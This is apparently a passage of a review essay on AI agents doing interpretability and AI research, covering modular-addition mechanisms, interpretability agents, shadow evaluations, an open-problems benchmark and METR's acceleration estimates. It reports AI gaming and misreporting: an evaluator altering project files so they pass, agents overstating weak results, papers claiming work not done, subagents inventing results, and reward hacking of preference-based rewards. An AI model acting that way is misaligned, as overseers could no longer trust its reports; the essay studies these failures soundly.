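The extra factor is the midpoint's distance from the center. It is 0.26 for 10 and 3, and zero for 1 and 7. A network can still answer every question correctly by using several circles with different frequencies, because numbers that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another.

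The Pizza explanation therefore predicts, unlike the Clock, that a network's scores depend on how far apart the inputs are. Zhong, Liu and colleagues tested this by restricting their networks to one circle at a time. In the network with fixed attention, accuracy fell to zero for certain differences between the inputs, while in an ordinary transformer it did not depend on the difference. On each of three circles, the Pizza formula explained 99% of the variation in the fixed-attention network's scores, compared with about 75% for the Clock formula. If a script had tested only the Clock formula, a researcher could easily have taken the 75% as a sign of a noisy Clock.

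Once people had described both algorithms, a script could tell them apart. Zhong, Liu and colleagues wrote two measures to do this and found that networks with stronger attention tended toward the Clock. But only 34% of their one-layer networks, and 6% to 12% of deeper ones, arranged the numbers in circles. Others placed the numbers along a line or a more complicated curve. The researchers could filter these networks out automatically, but left explaining them to future work.

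Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) later questioned whether the two algorithms are really different. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, they examined hundreds of trained networks and concluded that the Clock does not occur naturally. When they studied all the neurons with the same frequency together, they found that these neurons formed the flat disc that adding the two inputs would produce, in both kinds of network. They found the same disc in a supposed Clock network downloaded from Zhong, Liu and colleagues' files.

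Much the same team had already proposed a single algorithm for all of these networks in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja et al., 2025). In this algorithm, each frequency narrows the answer down to a set of numbers that lie close together on its circle, and combining several frequencies leaves only one number. On this view, the Clock and the Pizza are two ways to implement the same method.

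Part of the disagreement is about how large a difference has to be to count as a different algorithm, which depends on what someone wants to know. The extra factor in the Pizza formula matters for predicting which sums will be hard for a network, but not for estimating how many frequencies it needs. Researchers were still debating this for networks that only add two numbers almost three years after Nanda and colleagues' paper.

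### Agents that propose and test explanations

Khan and colleagues built an agent called HYVE to explain circuits that someone has already located. They tested it on networks with known mechanisms. Each network began as a short program, such as one that computes what fraction of the tokens so far are "x". A compiler turned the program into a transformer, and further training made the weights look more natural without changing what each component does. The benchmark has 84 of these circuits, with 163 components in total.

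HYVE receives examples of a network's inputs and outputs and a list of components, but not the original program. It studies one component at a time. In the "x" network, it found that a component in the first layer produced outputs of a different size for "x" than for other tokens, so it hypothesized that the component detects "x". It then planned to swap the component's outputs between "x" and other tokens. If the hypothesis was right, the final fraction should change as if the tokens themselves had changed. When a test refutes a hypothesis, HYVE revises it, trying up to three hypotheses per component. At the end, it gives each component one of five role labels and a written description, and infers what the whole circuit does.

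| | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3-Coder-30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct role labels | 74% | 79% | 76% | 67% |
| Quality of component descriptions (0 to 1) | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.25 |
| Correct descriptions of the whole task | 63% | 75% | 83% | 25% |
| Code that ran without errors | 52% | 93% | 80% | 62% |

All four models beat the 44% accuracy of always choosing the most common label, so they learned something about the components. Describing a component in words was harder than labeling it. The description scores are somewhat strict, since two models graded each description and the lower grade counted.

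The stronger models had more trouble testing hypotheses than forming them. In a sample of 17 components, nearly all the hypotheses from the three leading models followed from what they had observed. GPT-5.4 designed the best tests, but almost half of its code failed. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote code that ran, but its tests more often covered only part of the hypothesis.

Removing the tests altogether lowered accuracy on the whole task by only 1 to 14 percentage points, so the models' first guesses were often good. The tests are still important because they show which guesses to trust.

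A correct description of the task is also weak evidence that an agent has understood the circuit. Khan and colleagues compared HYVE with Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, on 31 of the circuits, using the same underlying model for both. Each described 77% of the tasks correctly, but Claude Code intervened on the network in only 15 of the 31 cases. In four, it inferred the task from the examples without loading the network.

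The ranking of models changed when Khan and colleagues tested HYVE on Meta's Llama-3-8B, a network that was not built from a program. They gave HYVE ten components that the network uses, or appears to use, to add three numbers. Human judges rated eight of Claude Sonnet 4.6's descriptions correct and two partly correct. They rated six of GPT-5.4's correct and three partly correct. Gemini 3.1 Pro had been best at describing tasks on the benchmark, but the judges rated only one of its descriptions correct and seven wrong. Its descriptions often presented a component as a cause of the answer because the component's activity was related to the answer, even when intervening on the component had little effect.

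This is only one circuit, but it is a reason to doubt that skill on the benchmark carries over to ordinary networks. All four models have successors, which probably write more reliable code. It is less clear whether they also design better tests.

### Mechanisms that agents report as new

*Mechanist*, a system by Wang, Fang and colleagues (2026), looks for mechanisms that nobody has described. It has separate agents for proposing hypotheses, running experiments, verifying the results and deciding what to revise. They can use a database of 13,000 studies of how AI models work and a library of 32 standard methods. In the published case studies, all the agents ran on Claude Opus 4.7.

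The most ambitious case study is about models confusing what someone believes with what is true. Suppose a prompt says that James believes the 2026 World Cup final is in Los Angeles, although it is in New Jersey. A model may then answer "Los Angeles" when asked where the final is, or "New Jersey" when asked what James believes. Earlier research had described such confusions. Mechanist searched Pythia-1B, a small open model, for the attention heads involved.

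Removing one head in layer 4 reduced accuracy on questions about the person's belief from 86% to 34%, while accuracy on questions about the facts stayed at 71%. Removing a group of heads in later layers reduced accuracy on the fact questions from 78% to 21% and raised accuracy on the belief questions to 100%. Mechanist concluded that the model has separate heads for the two kinds of question.

Several checks support this. Removing random heads changed little, and removing the chosen heads barely affected how well the model predicted ordinary text. Mechanist also found such heads in a larger Pythia model and in OLMo, a different model family. When it amplified the relevant heads in three Pythia models, accuracy rose by 3.5 to 15.3 percentage points, compared with 0.1 to 3.1 points from adding a hint to the prompt.

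This is good evidence that the heads matter, but weaker evidence that they represent beliefs. The layer 4 head might help the model copy an answer from the prompt, while the later heads recall facts learned in training. A model that could no longer recall the fact would answer "Los Angeles" to both questions. It would then do very well on questions about James's belief and badly on questions about the facts, which is what happened when Mechanist removed the later heads. To separate these explanations, one could mention Los Angeles in the prompt as James's birthplace instead of his belief and check whether the same heads still matter. Removing random heads cannot separate them, because random heads should matter little under either explanation.

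Another case study reports a new behavior. Mechanist trained a "teacher" model to give unsafe laboratory advice, kept only the teacher's safe answers, and trained a "student" model on them. The student gave unsafe responses to 48.6% of questions about laboratory safety that included images, compared with 18.3% for a student with an ordinary teacher. The filter may have missed some subtly bad advice, but that explanation is less plausible for a second experiment, in which the teacher preferred bananas and the filter removed every picture of a banana. When asked for its favorite fruit, the student drew a banana 25.6% of the time, compared with 2.1% for the control. These comparisons show that a preference can pass through the data, but not how.

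Wang, Fang and colleagues also gave Mechanist the main claims of 16 recent papers, without the papers or their code, and asked it to test them. Human experts gave it average scores between 83% and 92% on its use of data, experimental design, execution and analysis, about 9 to 13 points higher than Claude Code's. The test measures how well a system investigates a claim that someone else has stated, which is easier than thinking of the explanation. A language model, not a person, judged the novelty of Mechanist's own hypotheses. Wang, Fang and colleagues recommend that people set the research goals and success criteria.

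### Agents that search for features

Other agents study features, which are patterns of activity inside a network that often correspond to a recognizable concept. Researchers commonly extract them with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents the first network's activity at any moment as a combination of a few features from a large set. Each layer can have thousands of features, so someone studying a particular behavior first has to find the relevant ones.

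*Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) uses one agent to find features and another to explain them. If a user asks for features related to Spanish, the first agent runs a varied set of prompts and tests which features are more active on the Spanish ones. For each explanation it proposes, the second agent writes 12 texts that should activate the feature and 12 similar texts that should not, then revises the explanation if the results don't fit.

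A standard automatic label described one feature as responding to expressions of knowledge about technology and troubleshooting, but the agent's tests showed that it depended on informal French. For another feature, explanations as different as computer code and medical research remained about equally good, so the agent reported that no single label fit.

These examples are more persuasive than the overall results. A revised label scored higher than the original for 64% of features when the agent used GPT-4o mini and for 83% when it used Claude Sonnet 4. But the agent could revise each label up to four times. If four revised labels were only as good as the original, one of them would still score highest 80% of the time by chance.

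Agents may not yet gain much from the more elaborate tools for looking inside networks. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, cites a study in which agents got no clear advantage from activation oracles, which are models trained to answer questions about another model's internal activity. According to the review, explanations from an agent that studies only a model's behavior can still be useful if they predict what the model will do in new cases.

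### Checking an explanation when nobody knows the answer

Khan and colleagues could grade HYVE because they knew how each network worked, but nobody knows this for most networks. One alternative is to test whether an agent reaches the same explanation as human experts who have studied the same circuit. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) tried this with six published circuits and found several problems with the method.

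The agent, running Claude Opus 4.1, received a list of the components in each circuit. It proposed several hypotheses for each component, chose experiments to test them, and used an average of 14 tool calls before settling on an answer. It then grouped components that seemed to do the same job. OpenAI's GPT-5 compared the agent's explanations with the published ones and judged which ones matched. For comparison, a simpler system received a fixed set of experimental results and explained each component in a single pass.

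Both systems were competitive with the published analyses, although neither matched them consistently. The agent did about as well as the simpler system, so letting it choose its own experiments brought little measurable benefit. However, the score depended only on the final explanations, so the agent received no credit for the new prompts it often wrote to test whether a hypothesis held more generally.

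Some of the published explanations were doubtful. Earlier researchers had labeled one attention head in the model Pythia-160M a "previous-token" head, meaning that it attends to the token just before the current one. The agent's experiments did not consistently show this. When Haklay and colleagues checked 150 passages of ordinary text, the head attended most strongly to the previous token in only 42% of cases. An agent that described the head accurately could therefore lose points for disagreeing with the label.

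Some of the agent's answers could also have come from prior knowledge. One of the six circuits completes the sentence about Mary and John, which many papers have discussed. When Haklay and colleagues asked Claude about this circuit without running any experiments, it listed individual heads and what each one did. Its earlier work had not made this knowledge obvious, because it had not mentioned recognizing the circuit, had mostly avoided the original paper's terminology, and had made mistakes in its explanations. Claude could also guess a plausible mechanism for some of the less famous circuits from the task alone.

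To find out whether the systems were using the evidence or their memory, Haklay and colleagues gradually scrambled the experimental results for this circuit:

$$\text{result shown} = (1-\alpha)\times\text{original result} + \alpha\times\text{scrambled result}$$

At *α* = 0 the systems received the true results, and at *α* = 1 they received only scrambled ones. Their accuracy hardly changed until *α* exceeded 0.7, then fell sharply, which means they did not rely on memory alone. Below that point, they may have filled in the gaps from memory, or they may have recognized the pattern in results that were still 30% genuine.

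Haklay and colleagues also proposed a check that needs no published answer. If two heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should make little difference to the model. They exchanged separately the weights that determine where a head attends (KQ) and the weights that determine what information it passes on (OV). The distance between heads *h*<sub>1</sub> and *h*<sub>2</sub> is

$$\mathrm{dist}(h_1,h_2) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\sqrt{\mathrm{JSD}_{KQ}(h_1,h_2)} + \sqrt{\mathrm{JSD}_{OV}(h_1,h_2)}\right)$$

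where JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how much the exchange changes the model's probabilities for the next token. A distance of zero means that the exchange had no effect.

They used these distances to compute a silhouette score, which ranges from −1 to 1 and is high when each head is close to the others in its group and far from those in other groups. On five of the circuits, random groups averaged between −0.28 and −0.18, the agent's groups between −0.13 and 0.07, and the experts' groups between 0.02 and 0.21. The agent's groups were therefore more coherent than random ones but usually less coherent than the experts'. Even the experts' scores were low, so either their groups are loose or the measure misses some real similarities. For instance, two heads might do the same job but need their inputs in different forms because they are in different layers.

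The silhouette score tests whether heads belong together, but not whether the explanation of what they do is right. If an agent correctly separated the heads that copy "Mary" from those that suppress "John" but swapped the two descriptions, its score would not change. To test a description, researchers need a prediction that a rival description does not make. For example, Zhong, Liu and colleagues realized that a Pizza network restricted to one circle should fail on numbers opposite each other on that circle.

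### Running the code behind an explanation

Even a well-chosen test is useless if the code did not do what the paper describes. In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) built an evaluation system on Claude Code that reads a study's report, runs its code, and tries to reproduce its results. It also tests whether the findings hold for a new model or new data. They applied it to 30 projects on the inner workings of networks, 20 produced by agents and 10 by people.

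More than 90% of the projects failed at least one reproducibility check. Many of these failures were minor, such as missing software packages, but others undermined the explanation. One agent proposed a circuit to explain how a model handles unanswerable questions, but removing the circuit had only 0.73 times the effect of removing random components. Another agent wrote that its results strongly supported its hypothesis, although its circuit reproduced −4.2% of the behavior it was meant to explain.

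Human experts checked the same projects and found 87 failures. The system found 67 of these and 51 others that the experts missed. It agreed with the experts on more than 80% of checks, but agreement fell to about 45% when it could not run the code, so running the code seems essential. The experts took an average of 2.2 hours per project, while the system usually took under 30 minutes for an agent's project and about an hour for a human's project.

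These figures probably favor the system somewhat, because it ran three times and a failure found in any run counted, while only one person reviewed each project. The human experts also helped write the study. In early trials, the system sometimes changed a project's files so that the project would pass, and Bai and colleagues had to restrict its access.

Finding the 20 failures that only people caught often required a broader view of the project. In one, an agent reported that a neuron supported multilingual tasks in general, but the number it cited came from translation alone. People and the system also used different standards for deciding whether a mechanism appears in a new model. The system sometimes checked only whether the early layers played a similar role there, which the experts did not consider enough.

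## Carrying out a whole project without a human

An agent that carries out a whole project has to make all of these judgments in sequence, and a bad early decision can waste all the later work. Developers have often tried to prove their agents can do this by submitting agent-written papers for peer review. In 2025, AI Scientist-v2, a system from the Tokyo company Sakana AI, wrote three papers for a workshop at the ICLR conference, and one of them scored above the acceptance threshold.

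In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue that getting a paper accepted is weak evidence that an AI agent can do research. When the machine learning conference NeurIPS had two committees judge the same submissions, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of them. Developers can also submit many papers and report only the accepted ones. If each paper had a 10% chance of acceptance, a developer who submitted ten would have a 65% chance of getting at least one accepted.

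### Grading by people who know the question

Kirgis and colleagues propose a different test, which they call a shadow evaluation. An agent receives the central question of a paper that is not yet public and writes its own paper on it. The original paper's authors then grade the agent's paper as if they were reviewing it for a conference. The agent cannot find their answer online, and the graders have spent months on the same question.

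The team took two research questions from papers submitted to NeurIPS in 2026. The first was whether researchers can break a language model's personality into separate traits and control each one by changing the model's weights. The second was how to build a detector that warns when a certain kind of network has become less accurate. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use, further credit for GPUs, and full access to a computer and the internet.

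David Africa of the UK AI Security Institute gave the personality paper 2 out of 6, a rejection. Viet Nguyen of the University of Toronto gave the detector paper 1, a strong rejection.

### One run from start to finish

The detector project concerned networks such as TabPFN, which make predictions from tables of data. TabPFN takes some rows with known answers and predicts the answers for new rows without further training. If the new rows come from a different population, such as patients at another hospital, its accuracy can fall without warning. The detector had to recognize harmful changes and ignore harmless ones without knowing the right answers for the new rows. It could use the network's internal activity, and it was supposed to exploit a feature unique to these networks.

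The agent thought of six approaches and rejected all of them within the first 14 hours, after small experiments that mostly used artificial changes to the data. It had more than 100 hours left but never looked for a seventh. Instead, it decided to write a paper arguing that no such detector could work.

It handled the practical problems of the next few days well. When four rented GPU machines kept crashing, it traced the fault to a missing system directory. When a test on a second network seemed to contradict its conclusion, it checked the statistics and found an error. It also put its draft through ten rounds of AI review, revising each time. Every round ended in a "Weak Reject".

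The agent declared the paper finished with three and a half hours left. The researchers then gave it another 24 hours, which the six-day total includes. It submitted its final version with two hours left and 59% of its model budget unspent. Its own reviewer had given the paper another "Weak Reject".

The paper concluded that no detector can pick up a change in how the answers depend on the inputs if the inputs look the same. That is nearly true by definition, since the detector has no access to the answers. The paper also concluded that the network's internals offer no advantage in detecting other changes. Nguyen knew from experience that the signals the agent had tried do not work, so the agent's experiments were probably right. But he called it "a huge leap" to conclude from a few failed signals that no signal could work.

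The paper offered a detector that uses only the network's predictions. Nguyen considered it a copy of earlier methods. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the detector scored 0.76 on artificial changes but only 0.60 on real ones.

### Five kinds of failure

Kirgis and colleagues spent more than a hundred hours reading the agents' logs and identified five recurring failures. The first is poor judgment about how much evidence a good paper needs. In the personality project, the agent chose five traits by hand, including cheerfulness and formality, and measured each one mainly by counting words from a list. Africa pointed out that this measure may be circular, because a model trained on cheerful text will use cheerful words even if nothing deeper has changed. This was an error of construct validity, and more experiments with the same measure would not have corrected it.

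The second failure is that the agents weren't creative once their first ideas didn't work. Both graders found the agents' initial hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early ones. But when an experiment or a review went badly, the agents narrowed their claims instead of redesigning the experiment or rethinking the question. Africa observed that the hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one".

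Third, the agents did not backtrack far enough. They reran experiments and added checks, but neither abandoned its overall approach after the first day. They rarely started subagents with no knowledge of the failed attempts, though they routinely used subagents for other jobs.

The agents also managed their resources badly. The personality agent planned 42 hours of exploration, settled on a method after five hours, and finished with almost two thirds of its model budget unspent. Kirgis and colleagues suspect that models are poor at estimating how much they can do in an hour because they learned from text written by people, who work much more slowly.

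Finally, the agents drifted from their instructions. Both papers ran onto a tenth page despite a nine-page limit, so NeurIPS would have rejected them without review. One agent never used the review that the researchers had bought for it.

The team's members disagree about whether some of these failures came from a lack of creativity or from agents becoming locked into an early belief. The cause affects how to fix the problem, because starting again with an empty memory might help an agent that is locked in but would not help one that lacks creativity.

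### What went well

The agents did all the engineering without help. They reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. This surprised the team. Before the runs, nine of the eleven coauthors who answered the question expected an agent to get stuck in a loop of errors it could not resolve.

The researchers also found no sign that the agents hid or misrepresented results to make a paper more appealing. Subagents invented or misreported results five times, but the lead agent, which had instructions to check their work, caught all five.

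The graders found a few results interesting. In the personality project, the agent trained a model on the style of a misaligned model but not on harmful content, and the model did not become broadly misaligned. Africa knew of no published version of this result, which would help explain why training on insecure code can produce emergent misalignment. But Africa also suspected that misalignment did not appear largely because the agent's training sets were small, so the result needs a stronger test.

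### Reviews without priorities

The agents' own AI reviewers raised most of the objections that the experts later made. The final self-review of the detector project included Nguyen's main objection, that six failed statistics do not prove that the network's internals are useless. In the final self-review of the personality project, the AI reviewers questioned the word lists and noted that the agent had chosen traits that were easy to tell apart.

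However, the reviews listed these objections alongside many minor ones, and the agents gave them all similar weight. An agent can address a complaint about wording by changing a sentence, but if it does the same when told that its data cannot support its conclusion, the paper becomes more cautious and still has the flaw. Both agents also gave too much weight to the most lenient of their three outside review tools, which had recommended accepting early drafts.

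It is unclear how well the AI reviewers can recognize good research. The agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance, but both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have had the same record. *SoundnessBench* also gives reason for caution, since a stricter prompt did not make its models better judges on average. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that AI reviews might help train better agents, but the reviewers would need to recognize good papers as well as bad ones.

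### A second model, and the limits of two papers

To check whether the setup was to blame, the team repeated the detector project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, the company's own coding system. This agent also ran experiments that were too small and contributed nothing new. Its budgeting failed in the opposite way. It spent the whole $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on testing hypotheses, which left only a few hundred dollars for writing. It did find a real dataset in which the population had changed, whereas the first agent had relied almost entirely on artificial changes.

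The repeat makes it less likely that one model or one setup caused the failures, but a better setup might still help. Huxiu's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026), a Chinese version of a report in *Nature*, cites experts who thought the system had too few guardrails and that tighter control could solve some of its problems. Kirgis and colleagues had tried to improve the setup by giving Claude Fable 5 the logs of earlier trial runs. Fable 5 made sweeping changes based on single examples, and none of the changes seemed to fix the main problems.

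The graders knew that an AI system had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. Some members of the core team are also known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself explosively. The team published the reviews and the logs of one project so that others can check its interpretation.

The study also has no expert baseline, because nobody gave a skilled researcher the same question, the same budget and six days. The original authors had worked for months. A person with six days might also have written a weak paper, but probably would not have left most of the budget unspent. The agents had to submit a paper and could not report that they had found nothing worth publishing, which may have led the detector agent to overstate its conclusion. But the graders objected mainly to the choice of data and the reasoning, and more time would not necessarily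 have improved either.

Two projects are too few to estimate how often agents fail, and all the models involved now have successors. The team plans to test more papers with newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5. Kapoor and Narayanan say in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026) that they will repeat shadow evaluations regularly. No results from these follow-ups seem to be public yet.

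### Fifteen open problems

*Into the Unknown* (October 2026) is a larger study that includes some of those newer models. Lee, Kim and colleagues asked ten scientists, nearly all from US national laboratories, to propose unpublished follow-ups to their own papers. The 15 resulting problems come mostly from physics, chemistry, materials science and quantum computing, with a few from machine learning. About half are exploratory, such as finding how much hardware noise a quantum algorithm can tolerate, so the agent has to choose an experiment that would answer the question.

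The scientists also listed the conditions a successful paper would have to meet. Unlike the agents in the shadow evaluations, these agents received the full list in advance. They had the original paper with its code and data, as much time as they wanted, and up to five rounds to review and improve their work.

A submission was valid only if its claims were trustworthy, its required files were complete, and its results reached the scientist's standard. None of the 135 submissions from nine agents was valid. The table shows six of these agents.

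| | Trustworthiness conditions met | Other conditions met | Submissions meeting every trustworthiness condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 98% | 84% | 11 of 15 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 90% | 80% | 4 of 15 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89% | 75% | 6 of 15 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 67% | 71% | 0 of 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 65% | 60% | 0 of 15 |
| Kimi K3 | 57% | 53% | 0 of 15 |

The score of zero is partly a result of the scoring rule, which works like exact match on a long answer. Suppose a problem had 30 conditions besides trustworthiness, and GPT-6 Astra met each one independently with a probability of 0.84. Its chance of meeting them all would be

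$$0.84^{30} \approx 0.005$$

or about one in 200. Some of the conditions also concern record-keeping. In all, 128 submissions lacked adequate files or records, such as a plan with a timestamp from before the experiments, and a scientist might forgive that.

Most submissions still fall short under a more lenient rule that requires meeting at least 90% of the conditions for scientific success. GPT-6 Astra met this threshold on four of the 15 problems, and Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each met it on three. Across all nine agents, 83 submissions missed the scientists' specific targets, and 104 had inadequate analysis or explanations.

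Most submissions (114) also failed the trustworthiness test. In 90 of them the paper did not match the code, in 85 the reported numbers contradicted the evidence, and in 68 the paper claimed work that the agent had not done. Lee and colleagues call these submissions dishonest, but some of the mismatches could be mistakes.

Claude Opus 4.8 failed this test on all 15 problems, although Kirgis and colleagues found no significant cheating by the same model. They looked for deliberate misrepresentation, while a single mismatch was enough to fail this test. Their lead agent also had instructions to double-check results.

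GPT-6 Astra graded all of the papers, including its own. It graded each one four times, and a condition counted as met only if at least three of the four gradings found it met. Repeated grading reduces random errors but would not remove a bias toward work like its own.

### Checking, backtracking and cutting corners

Lee and colleagues read the records of 64 submissions to find out why agents failed when they knew the conditions. In 58, the agent checked its own work too leniently. Claude Fable 5, for example, planned to test four types of model in two settings each, but the script that launched the experiments included only one setting. The agent then wrote a program to check for missing runs against the script's list instead of the original plan. The program reported that all 41 runs were complete, although four planned runs had never started. Later reviews relied on the same program, so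 they repeated the error.

In 34 records, the agent noticed that it had missed a requirement but did not go back to fix it. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol found that its method performed worse than the existing one when trained on the full dataset. It tried many times to improve the method, then acknowledged missing its target and wrote the paper anyway. Kirgis and colleagues found the same failure to backtrack. In 21 records, the agent replaced the required work with something easier, such as fewer experiments.

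Letting an agent run longer doesn't seem to help. DeepSeek-V4-Pro worked for a median of 19.5 hours per problem, compared with 2.9 hours for GPT-5.6 Sol, but met far fewer of the conditions. Lee and colleagues also found no meaningful relationship between time and quality across problems attempted by the same agent. Harder problems may take longer and yield worse results, so this comparison cannot rule out some benefit from extra time.

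Newer models did considerably better. Claude Opus 4.8, the model in the main shadow evaluations, met 65% of the trustworthiness conditions and 60% of the other conditions, while Claude Opus 5.5 met 90% and 80%. A shadow evaluation with a current model would therefore probably find fewer false claims and missing pieces. It is harder to predict whether the model would also abandon a failing approach sooner, because these scores do not measure that separately.

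Both studies gave the agent its question, so neither tested a project that an agent had chosen. Both also require more of the agent than TasteVal does, where the model gets a score that shows whether each new attempt is an improvement.

### What laboratories delegate

Developers of research agents still rely on people for parts of the process. Sakana AI's latest system can run alone, but researchers can also steer it. Lange, Grillotti and colleagues (2026), in *The Agentic Scientist*, write that fully autonomous agents explore a limited range of ideas and tend to pursue short-term gains in a score. A development version of Sakana's system helped produce a paper that people checked and edited before the ALIFE 2026 conference accepted it.

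The largest companies mostly describe how much code their models write. In *When AI Builds Itself* (June 2026), Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Claude writes much of that code, while the engineer directs and reviews the work. Anthropic says the figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it counts lines of code and not their quality. Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that about 88% of its code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute.

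Figures on code are weak evidence of who makes the scientific decisions. OpenAI came closer to describing a delegated project in July, when it said that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped with the later training of a smaller model and saved researchers several weeks. Kirgis and colleagues point out that the 81-page document on the model's safety and abilities does not mention this.

For its first Frontier Risk Report, in May 2026, METR examined non-public evidence from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to Kanke, METR found no evidence that agents set research agendas or made budget decisions. The report predates GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, so practice may have changed since.

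Surveys of staff are a weak substitute for such evidence. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* reports that one of 18 researchers in an internal survey thought Claude Mythos Preview could already replace an entry-level research scientist. That one answer could easily reflect an unusual reading of the question. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's use of a staff survey in an earlier risk report and warned that people find it hard to give well-calibrated answers to such questions. It also found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no".

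### Faster research without delegated judgment

The most detailed outside evidence on how AI affects a laboratory's research is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Over 11 weeks, METR reviewed internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR estimated Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to help from AI.

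The estimate is uncertain, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyzes the benchmarks and falling to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. Outsiders also cannot check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR accepts no payment for its work, although AI companies give it access to their models.

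AI can speed up research this much even if people still make the important judgments. Suppose agents make a share *f* of the work *s* times as fast and leave the rest unchanged. Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, gives the overall speedup:

$$\text{speedup} = \frac{1}{(1-f) + f/s}$$

If agents do half of the work 100 times as fast and people do the other half at the old pace, the project takes 0.505 of the original time, a speedup of about 2. Making the agents faster still would hardly help, because people's half already takes up nearly all of that time. If agents could do 90% of the work at that speed, the speedup would be about 9. A doubling is therefore consistent with agents writing code and running experiments while people choose the questions and interpret the results, but it does not prove that Anthropic divides the work this way.

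Researchers disagree about what follows. Kapoor and Narayanan expect rapid progress on work that a program can check, such as making models more efficient, but do not think this alone will lead to explosive progress. Cotra argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that if the acceleration compounds, a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.

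The disagreement depends partly on how much of AI development is open-ended. If laboratories can make most of their progress by improving known scores, agents that cannot yet plan a good paper may still speed up AI development a great deal. Kirgis and colleagues say they do not know how much of it is open-ended.

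## Whether research judgment can be trained

A model might learn research judgment from examples, the way neural networks learned to recognize faces. It would need many examples of choices between ideas or experiments, and a signal that shows which choice was better.

Researchers usually train a model on pairs of ideas, rewarding it when it correctly predicts which one did better. They often count an answer as correct only if the model picks the right idea whichever is shown first, so random guessing scores 25%.

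### Signals of a good choice

| Signal | Cost | Delay | Main source of noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts' preferences | High, because experts have to read every proposal | Almost none | Experts disagree and can share a mistake |
| Citations | Very low | Years | Fame and fashion attract citations |
| Published benchmark results | Low | Until both ideas are published | Ideas that failed seldom appear |
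| New experiments | High for anything large | Minutes to months | Faulty code can sink a good idea |
| Records of researchers' decisions | Low | Until researchers release their code | The decision may have been a bad one |

Signals that are easy to collect provide far more data than researchers' labels. The ten researchers who labeled TASTE produced 92 usable pairs, enough for a rough test but far too few for training. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) built 720,341 pairs from citation counts.

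However, a model that learns from the cheap signals rarely sees what would have happened to the ideas researchers rejected.

A signal is also less reliable for training than for testing, because the model learns whatever earns the reward. *TIGER* (2026) describes a system that learns one researcher's preferences, and warns that a model can earn a reward based on them with polished wording, repackaged literature or unsupported claims of finished experiments. The system therefore rewrites ideas in neutral language and adds separate quality checks.

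### Predicting citations

Tong and colleagues trained open models to predict which of two papers from the same field and period had significantly more citations, based on their titles and abstracts. They used reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded answers more likely. Training raised the accuracy of Alibaba's Qwen3-30B from 69.7% to 82.7%, slightly above GPT-5.4's 81.6%.

The gain carried over to new papers and partly to new fields. Training raised accuracy from 71.7% to 83.1% on papers from 2025, which were published after the training data ended. A version trained only on computer science improved from 64.4% to 70.9% on physics, about 40% of the gain from training on all fields. Gains of 8 to 12 points remained when both papers were linked to the same professor or covered similar topics, so famous authors and popular subjects do not fully explain the improvement.

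This is the clearest case of trained judgment carrying over to new topics, but it is judgment about what other researchers will cite.

Tong and colleagues also trained another model to propose ideas, using a small version of their judge to supply the reward. Three language models rated the trained model's ideas above those of the same model before training in 81.5% of comparisons. With an untrained judge, the figure was 73.0%, so much of the improvement did not depend on the citation data. *Learning to Ideate for Scientific Impact* (Kale, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) reports a similar rise in estimated impact from a reward based on citations. Tong and colleagues did not carry out their model's ideas, and Stanford's earlier experiment showed how much reviewers can overrate ideas before anyone tries them.

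### Predicting which idea works better

Benchmark results are closer to what a researcher wants to know. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) collected 11,488 pairs of published ideas from public leaderboards in language processing and trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to predict which idea in a pair had scored higher on a given benchmark. The table compares two trained versions with larger models.

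| Test pairs | Trained to answer directly | Trained to reason first | Larger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 869 from the same leaderboards as the training pairs | 77.1% | 71.4% | GPT-5: 61.1% |
| 705 from other fields, such as speech synthesis | 45.7% | 49.1% | GPT-5: 46.0% |
| 1,750 collected by another group | 63.4% | 67.5% | GPT-4.1 with document retrieval: 51.4% |

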